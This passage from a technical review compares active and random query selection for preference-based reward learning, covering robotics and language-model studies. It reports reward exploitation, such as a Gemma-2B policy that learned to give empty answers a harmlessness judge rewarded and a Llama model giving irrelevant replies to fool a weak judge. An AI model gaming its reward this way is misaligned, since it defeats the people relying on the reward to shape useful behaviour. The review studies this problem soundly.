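The 12 tasks covered simulated robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each had a pool of 150,000 pairs, and each run used 8 starting labels and 60 more chosen one at a time. Simulated judges picked the worse clip in roughly 5–15% of pairs. The score was the log-likelihood of held-out labels, averaged over the course of labelling and normalised. The table gives the results of one-sided bootstrap tests over 12 seeds. Its last column combines the reported differences to show how far each random version trailed the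 active version of PreferenceEKF.

| Method | Active minus random | p-value | Random version's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | <0.001 | 0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | <0.001 | 0.04 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.23 |

Active selection helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling, but not dropout. Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own method with active selection only matched the same method with random sampling.

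An active rule can help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where a label would add information. Dropout's estimate depends partly on the share of units it switches off (30% in this study), so it can stay high where existing labels already determine the reward, and the rule then selects pairs whose labels add little. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also found that dropout often did worse than random queries, this time measured by the return of trained policies. Ensembles usually did at least as well as random queries in that paper, but on a traffic-merging task, random queries scored 110.1 and the four active rules scored between 84.2 and 92.1.

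A good uncertainty estimate doesn't guarantee a gain from active selection either. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, although Zhou and Biyik measured this on only one task with three seeds. It probably gained little from active selection because it already learned so much from random pairs. With random pairs, it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active selection, so fitting the reward better helped more than choosing better pairs. A large reported gain from active selection with an ensemble may mostly reflect how slowly the ensemble learns from random pairs.

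The selection rule mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik replaced expected information with disagreement or entropy, neither of the two best methods did better than its random version. Variance can be a poor measure of information when outcomes are lopsided. Suppose two networks are equally plausible. In pair A, one gives a clip a 60% chance of winning and the other gives it 40%. In pair B, they give it 99% and 80%. The variance of their predictions is slightly larger for pair A (0.010 against 0.009), but a label on pair B should provide nearly three times as much information (0.058 nats against 0.020), because a loss for the clip would almost rule out the network that predicted 99%.

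With real labels from a crowd of annotators, no method fitted the data well and no active version beat its random counterpart. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which none of the five methods was designed to represent.

They also trained policies on the learned rewards, and these reached similar true returns whichever method had produced the reward, even dropout, whose rewards predicted labels far worse. The training used a fixed set of recorded behaviour and an algorithm that avoids actions outside it, so the policies had little chance to find behaviour that the reward overrated. The study therefore shows differences in reward accuracy but was very unlikely to detect a difference in exploitation.

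### Querying where the policy acts

A learned reward can become more accurate on average without improving in the states the current policy visits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that has to cross a square to reach a goal. When they ran PEBBLE with uniform and with disagreement-based selection, both rules often chose clips from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit, so the labels had little effect on what the policy learned next.

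The problem grows as the store fills. If the store holds 200 runs of equal length, a uniformly drawn pair has a 1 in 400 chance of having both clips come from the latest ten runs. Selecting pairs by disagreement can make this worse, since reward networks tend to disagree about behaviour that few labels cover, including behaviour the policy has abandoned.

Hu and colleagues instead pick pairs at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten. They also take half the data for updating the policy's value estimates from those runs, and cut each labelled pair into shorter pairs with the same label. PEBBLE and a related algorithm select pairs by disagreement from a less relevant pool. With simulated judges who made no mistakes, Hu and colleagues' method had higher true returns than both algorithms on all six locomotion tasks, and it learned more from the same number of labels on three robot-arm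 tasks.

Hu and colleagues' method makes three changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from each. When they added the changes one by one, selecting recent clips helped, but the method performed best only when the value updates were changed too. The method also uses a single reward network, so it can't measure disagreement between networks, and the main comparison doesn't show whether an active selection rule would improve results within the recent runs.

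Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store lowered the returns. In a control task, the team can follow the earlier advice to reserve some labels for random pairs by drawing those pairs from recent runs, because the labels are meant to test the reward on behaviour that still matters. It should still keep its old labels when it refits the reward.

If judges are shown only recent behaviour, they see an exploit only after the policy has found it. This works while labels keep arriving, as they do in Preference-Based Reward Repair, which compares the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy. Once labelling stops, nothing corrects the reward as the policy keeps changing. On some of the harder tasks, true returns stopped improving when labelling stopped. The curves would also have shown a collapse if there had been one. A plateau is only weak evidence of exploitation, because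 it can also come from ordinary limits on learning.

### Choosing queries by their effect on behaviour

A selection rule can, instead of restricting the pool, ignore differences between rewards that would not change behaviour. Suppose four rewards are equally plausible, and A1 and A2 lead to one behaviour while B1 and B2 lead to another. A query that separates A1 and B1 from A2 and B2 provides one bit of information, as does a query that separates the A rewards from the B rewards, but the team learns which behaviour is right only from the second query.

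Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, turn this into a formula. The team chooses a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similar two rewards are in the respects it cares about, and then picks the query $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(q \mid Q,w)\,P(q \mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(q \mid Q,w)\right]}.$$

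Here $q$ runs over the possible answers, and $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the current beliefs about the reward. The formula gives the expected similarity of two plausible rewards after the judge has answered. In the example, if $f$ is 1 when two rewards lead to the same behaviour and 0 otherwise, the query that separates A from B scores 1 and the other scores 1/2. The team can estimate the expectations from one set of sampled rewards, without refitting the reward for every possible query and answer.

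Ellis and colleagues tested versions of $f$ that compare two rewards by their predictions of judges' answers, their rankings of a set of runs, and their distance under a standard measure for reward functions. In one experiment, simulated judges compared ways for one robot arm to feed a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different arm. The learned reward matched the true reward on the second arm better when pairs were chosen using these versions of $f$ than when they were chosen to maximise information about all the parameters. These versions also did better on artificial data and on a text task.

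These experiments measured agreement between rewards, not true return, and the comparison was with information gain, not random sampling. Ellis and colleagues note that a policy's return can be misleading when training fails, which is a good reason to measure the reward separately. But the experiments did not optimise the learned rewards, so they could not have revealed exploitation.

An earlier rule comes closer to searching for exploits. It finds two plausible rewards that each give a low score to the other's highest-scoring run, and asks judges to compare those two runs. If one of the rewards overrates a bad behaviour, its highest-scoring run is likely to show that behaviour, so the judges see it. However, the team must be able to find the highest-scoring run for any reward, which takes a lot of computation in most control tasks.

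### D-optimal batches with randomised exploration

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that search by training policies on randomly drawn plausible rewards. They then use D-optimal design to choose which of the resulting runs judges should compare. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features.

1. Fit the weights $\hat w$ to the labels collected so far and train a comparison policy on them.
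2. Draw a plausible reward from a normal distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance proportional to $V^{-1}$, where $V$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the labelled pairs plus a small prior.
3. Train a policy on the drawn reward and pair one of its runs with a run from the comparison policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without asking for labels until labelling all the new pairs would raise the determinant of $V$ by a set factor.
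5. Pick pairs greedily for their effect on the determinant, and stop once it reaches the value that one label on every pair would have given.
6. Send the chosen pairs to judges and return to step 1.

The labels haven't ruled out any of the drawn rewards. If one of them overrates some behaviour, the policy trained on it will tend to produce that behaviour, and judges may then see the behaviour before the final policy learns it.

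To illustrate the stopping rule in step 5, suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and a batch has 95 pairs that differ by one unit in speed and 5 that differ by one unit in balance. Labelling every pair once gives a determinant of $96 \times 6 = 576$. Using 23 labels on each kind of pair gives $24 \times 24 = 576$, so 46 labels reach the same determinant as 100. But this requires labelling some of the 5 balance pairs repeatedly, and in practice the repeated labels have to come from different judges. If each pair could have only one label, the team would have to label all 100 to reach the same determinant.

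Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the method's total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, while the number of batches grows only as $\log T$. In the worst case, any method with regret of that order needs a number of labels proportional to $T$, so their result does not guarantee that the design saves labels in every problem.

The main experiment used one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with simulated preferences and ten runs per method. All versions came close to a policy trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal selection reached the highest true reward and used far fewer labels than the same algorithm without it. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of selection better than most comparisons do, since both collect trajectories in the same way. However, the version without D-optimal selection labels every pair. A random subset of the same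 size as the D-optimal one would have been a fairer baseline, because it might also have been enough on such a simple task.

The experiment tracked the true reward of each round's policy, so a collapse would have been visible. But new labels kept correcting the learned reward, and balancing a pole offers few ways to score well without doing the task. A harder test would freeze the rewards learned from designed and random pairs before training new policies on them.

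## Active selection and random sampling in language models

Active selection could work better or worse for language models than for simulated robots. Pretraining gives a reward model useful features before it sees any comparisons, so it may learn quickly even from random pairs. But two answers to the same prompt often have nearly the same content, and labeling such a pair adds little information. Most of the studies again use a larger model in place of human judges.

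### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active selection by fitting a 417-million-parameter reward model to human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each selection rule could reveal 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000. For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one the rule ranked highest.

One experiment compared random selection with three active methods: choosing near-ties, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, and a form of Thompson sampling that picks one ensemble member at random and takes the pair to which it gives the highest reward. Over five seeds, none was significantly more accurate than random selection, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

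To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated judge, so that they knew the true win probability of every pair. The ensemble's variance predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for 3 members and at most 0.36 for 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

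The experiment was also unlikely to show much advantage for any selection rule over random sampling. Even when trained on all the labels, a model of this size agreed with people on only about 62% of test pairs, so the best choice of 4,096 labels could probably have gained only a few percentage points over a random one. Gleave and Irving did not train a policy on the learned rewards.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They used double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and compares the top-scoring answer under each. This method reached high performance with far fewer queries, and both the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule mattered. However, their language model stayed fixed while the reward model learned, so no policy could learn to exploit the reward.

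### Choosing two answers out of thirty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt. Each rule picked two of the 30 answers, and a large language model rated both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one in the pair.

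After every 64 prompts, they updated a reward model made of 20 small heads on a frozen network. The spread of the heads' scores set a lower and an upper bound on each answer's reward. Five of the rules use these bounds. To see how these rules differ, suppose a prompt has four answers with the following bounds.

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
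| C | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.9 | −1.1 |

A and B are both good, D is bad, and the reward model knows little about C.

| Rule | How it picks a pair | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Finds the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the highest, then redraws until a different answer comes first | A and B |
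| MaxMinLCB | Takes the answer with the best worst-case chance against its rivals, then the rival most likely to beat it | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Takes the highest answer in one draw of plausible scores and the lowest in another | Usually A and D |
| DeltaUCB | Finds the pair in which one answer could most convincingly beat the other | A and D |

InfoMax picks C and D because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options by comparing two at a time. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB based on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

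The other four rules don't use the bounds. One is random selection. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always prefers a 32-billion-parameter model's answer to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. The ninth rule rates four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others, and it did about as well as random selection.

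Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO and averaged the model's gains on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. They also fitted a separate reward model to each set and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. All gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Rating of preferred answer | Rating of rejected answer | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
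|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For training a policy, random pairs were better than those chosen by any of the three dueling-bandit rules, but much worse than those chosen by the two large-gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB each produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs did.

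### Why reducing uncertainty did not help the policy

DTS and MaxMinLCB found the best answers, as intended, but then compared one excellent answer with another. The average gap between the two answers' ratings was below 0.3 points, so DPO had little difference to learn from.

InfoMax failed for another reason, which was that it kept selecting answers from smaller, older models. The large recent models almost always received ratings near 5, so the reward model's uncertainty about their answers was low. The smaller, older models sometimes gave good answers and often gave bad ones, which made their ratings harder to predict. The preferred answers in InfoMax's pairs had an average rating of 3.67, barely above the 3.56 average of the rejected answers under random selection, so DPO was training the policy to prefer one mediocre answer to another.

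Choosing uncertain pairs did no harm when they were used to fit a reward. InfoMax gained 0.297 on RewardBench 2 and random selection gained 0.278, a difference small enough that Melikidze and colleagues treat it as noise (their threshold is 0.02). The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training a policy directly on the most uncertain pairs, but it provides much less evidence about using them to estimate a reward.

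Unlike D-optimal selection, InfoMax adds up the separate uncertainties of the two answers, even though errors that the answers share cancel in a comparison. It also doesn't account for whether other pairs in the batch already cover the same direction.

The DeltaQwen data set produced the best policy under DPO but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the poor reward model on the data set's lack of diversity. If the preferred answer in every pair comes from one large model and the other from one small model, a reward model can probably fit the data by recognising which model wrote each answer, which is of little use for scoring other answers. A team that plans to fit a reward shouldn't choose its pairs based on DPO results.

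### How much the large-gap results depend on the set-up

When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB still had large average gains after DPO (0.114 and 0.101), but their averages on RewardBench 2 fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random selection. Tuning may have inflated the original figures, because the researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score. Random selection has no such settings to tune.

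DeltaUCB beat random selection on RewardBench 2 by between 0.023 and 0.061 with all four collections of prompts tested. A small advantage for fitting rewards is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about DPO.

The advantage in policy training also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different loss functions on the same pairs.

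| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |

With SimPO, random pairs nearly matched actively selected ones but needed far more data. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than any selection rule with DPO, so changing the loss function helped more than changing the pairs. The only disastrous result was for InfoMax with IPO, where the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero, but this was a single run.

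The candidate pool mattered at least as much as the selection rule. Using DRTS and DPO throughout, Melikidze and colleagues found an average gain of 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest. The last gain was smaller than the one from random selection with the full pool. If every candidate is good, there are no large gaps to select for. This is a problem for teams that draw all their answers from the policy they are training.

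None of these tests shows whether a policy exploited its reward. Melikidze and colleagues measured benchmark scores at the end of training and didn't compare policies at equal distances from the reference policy. One of their early experiments does support the warning about accuracy benchmarks. They considered replacing the judge with a reward model that scored much higher on RewardBench 2 (0.839 against 0.744), but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

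### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating the answers that the judge compares. The experiments used four small language models, with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

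The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives each of its own answers a low probability. From those prompts, it then takes the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

This rule is quite unlike D-optimal selection. It has no information matrix, so it doesn't use the information from earlier labels, and it prefers pairs that the policy already ranks clearly. If the judge agrees with the policy's ranking, the label changes the policy little under DPO. At an implicit reward gap of 3, such a label has about a tenth of the effect it would have at a gap of 0. Early in training, when the policy has hardly moved from its reference, the gaps are mostly noise.

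Oh and colleagues measured the trained policy's win rate, which is how often the judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model. They tested 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three seeds each. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of them, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family. With the full GPT-5 model as judge, the win rate on general instructions was 54.7% for random selection and 49.0% for active selection, so the policy trained with active selection was no better than the starting model.

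Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. At an assumed $4 per hour for a GPT-sized graphics processor, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle. That is a lot compared with the cost of labels from a small reward model, but very little compared with the cost of human labels.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because pretrained models need little steering and their own answers already make informative pairs. This fits the earlier calculation, where random pairs drawn from the policy cover the directions in which the policy varies most. But Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, so a rule that tracked uncertainty about the reward might have done better.

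### Rising win rates and collapsing policies

The same judge supplied the labels and the win rates, so a high win rate could mean that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

In one harmlessness run, the judge was Beaver, a reward model built for safety, and the policy was Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, every sampled answer was empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to above 70% because an empty answer is harmless and the judge rewarded it. With DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama model learned to give fluent but irrelevant replies. For example, it answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

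The table lists every combination in which either selection rule lost more than 5 points of benchmark accuracy on average. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
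| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| General instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| General instructions | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| General instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

According to Oh and colleagues, active selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, where random selection sometimes ruined the policy's abilities and active selection didn't. They suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings.

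The standard deviations show that there is little evidence for this. An average of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 would result if one seed lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. If each of the other highly variable results also reflects one collapsed run, random selection had six collapses in 81 runs and active selection had three. Nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. Active selection also failed to protect Gemma-2B on general instructions, where Skywork, a strong reward model, was the judge.

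The most consistent difference is for Qwen3-1.7B with DeBERTa. Both selection rules reached win rates of 97% or more, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points with random selection and only 2.1 with active selection, a gap of about three standard errors. This is one result out of 27, though, and active selection may have moved the policy less. On the harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection had lower win rates and slightly better benchmark accuracy for all three models, as we would expect from weaker optimisation. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help to show whether active selection really reduces exploitation or only weakens optimisation.

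### Ten times fewer labels in online training

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a large benefit in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They compared four procedures, training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a simulated judge, a much larger reward model trained on human choices.

| Procedure | Answers compared | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting model | After all labels have arrived |
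| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | After every 25,600 labels, starting again from the initial model |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair among 16 answers from the current policy | After every 64 labels |

The information-directed procedure sends the judge the pair on which 100 small networks disagree most, measured by the variance of their predicted win probabilities. Christiano and colleagues also selected pairs by disagreement in control tasks.

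With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy matched an offline policy trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated judge would prefer the policy's answer to the starting model's.

Only part of this tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs. Unlike the offline procedure, the information-directed one also draws answers from the current policy, updates both models continually and uses a modified training signal. Comparing the online and information-directed procedures best isolates pair selection, since both draw 16 answers from the current policy and update after every batch. The two procedures' reward models have slightly different final layers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex layer didn't improve the other procedures.

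The information-directed procedure did better than the online one, so choosing pairs apparently helped. The results are shown as curves, and the text doesn't state how many labels this choice saved. The Salt's newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* likewise concludes that online and periodic training improved on the offline procedure but still did worse than the information-directed one.

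One of the paper's examples suggests why selection would help. The prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." If 14 of the 16 answers said "positive" and two said "neutral", a random pair would contain both opinions only 23% of the time, and most labels would reveal only the judge's preferences about style, such as punctuation.

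### Preventing the collapse of online training

Without a change to the training signal, the win rate under online training rose for a while and then collapsed. The win rate comes from the simulated judge, so true reward fell. Exploitation, unstable training or both could have caused the fall.

Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the training signal for both answers in a pair. Without the nudge, an answer's signal is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. If the better answer has a 70% chance of winning, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2, so training raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. A nudge of 0.05 changes the signals to 0.25 and −0.15. This probably helps by keeping probability on answers that the policy already gives, instead of letting it drift to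 answers that nobody has compared.

The researchers demonstrated the nudge with randomly chosen pairs, which shows that changing the training can prevent a collapse without changing the pairs. The demonstration leaves open whether better-chosen pairs alone could have prevented it.

### Projecting a thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used in their way would match a billion offline labels. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation, not a measurement. They fitted the following curve to the win rate $w$ of each procedure after $n$ labels:

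$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The parameter $b$ sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of information-directed labels, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of $b$. When information-directed labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the offline labels needed increase 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, so the ratio must be about 2.2. If it were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

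The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, which exploitation could prevent.

Even the measured saving may be hard to obtain with human judges. Reaching 20,000 labels in batches of 64 requires more than 300 model updates, with new labels arriving before each one. A team that receives labels weekly can do something like the periodic procedure, but not the online one. The simulated judge also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and it both supplied the labels and evaluated the result.

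### Uncertain pairs for the reward, clear gaps for the policy

InfoMax and the information-directed procedure both select pairs whose winner is uncertain, but InfoMax produced worse policies than random selection, while the information-directed procedure produced better ones. This is partly because InfoMax could select answers from small, erratic models, whereas Asghari and colleagues compared only answers from the policy they were training.

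How the labels are used probably matters more. The ActiveUltraFeedback experiments trained the policy directly on the pairs that the judge had labelled. Asghari and colleagues used the labelled pairs mainly to improve the reward model, which then scored new answers without further labelling. Three quarters of the pairs used to train their policy combined one of the highest-scoring answers to a prompt with one of the lowest-scoring. They therefore labelled uncertain pairs but trained the policy mostly on pairs with a large gap in predicted score.

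This supports the earlier advice to choose the gap according to the pair's purpose. It also means that a team can't predict how a selection rule will perform without specifying how the policy will learn from the labels. Using the learned reward's highest-scoring answers invites exploitation, but in this experiment new labels on the current policy's answers kept correcting the reward.

### What the language-model studies measured

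The table covers these studies and the main earlier ones that compared ways of choosing pairs for language models. The last column shows whether each study met the standard set out earlier by tracking the true reward during training and comparing designed with random pairs at equal KL divergence.

| Study | Selection rule | Baseline | Outcome measured | Was exploitation tested directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
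| Gleave and Irving | Near-ties, ensemble variance, Thompson sampling | Random pairs | Held-out accuracy | No, they trained no policy |
| Das and colleagues | Greedy D-optimal selection without $p(1-p)$ | Random pairs | Held-out accuracy and win rate after training | No |
| Shen and colleagues | D-optimal selection on the last layer | Random pairs and five other rules | Rank correlation and true reward under best-of-500 | Partly, at one level of optimisation |
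| Han and colleagues | Policy-weighted design | First pairs in the pool | True reward against KL divergence; win rate in the largest test | Partly, in a small model |
| Du and colleagues | D-optimal and policy-weighted designs | Random pairs | Loss of a policy computed from a formula | No, they trained no language model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Three dueling-bandit rules and two large-gap rules | Random pairs and three fixed rules | Benchmark scores of policies and reward models | No |
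| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then large implicit reward gaps | Random pairs | Judge's win rate and benchmark accuracy | Partly, without matching KL divergence |
| Asghari and colleagues | Largest variance in predicted win probability | Random pairs, online and offline | Simulated judge's win rate as labels accumulate | Partly, without matching KL divergence |
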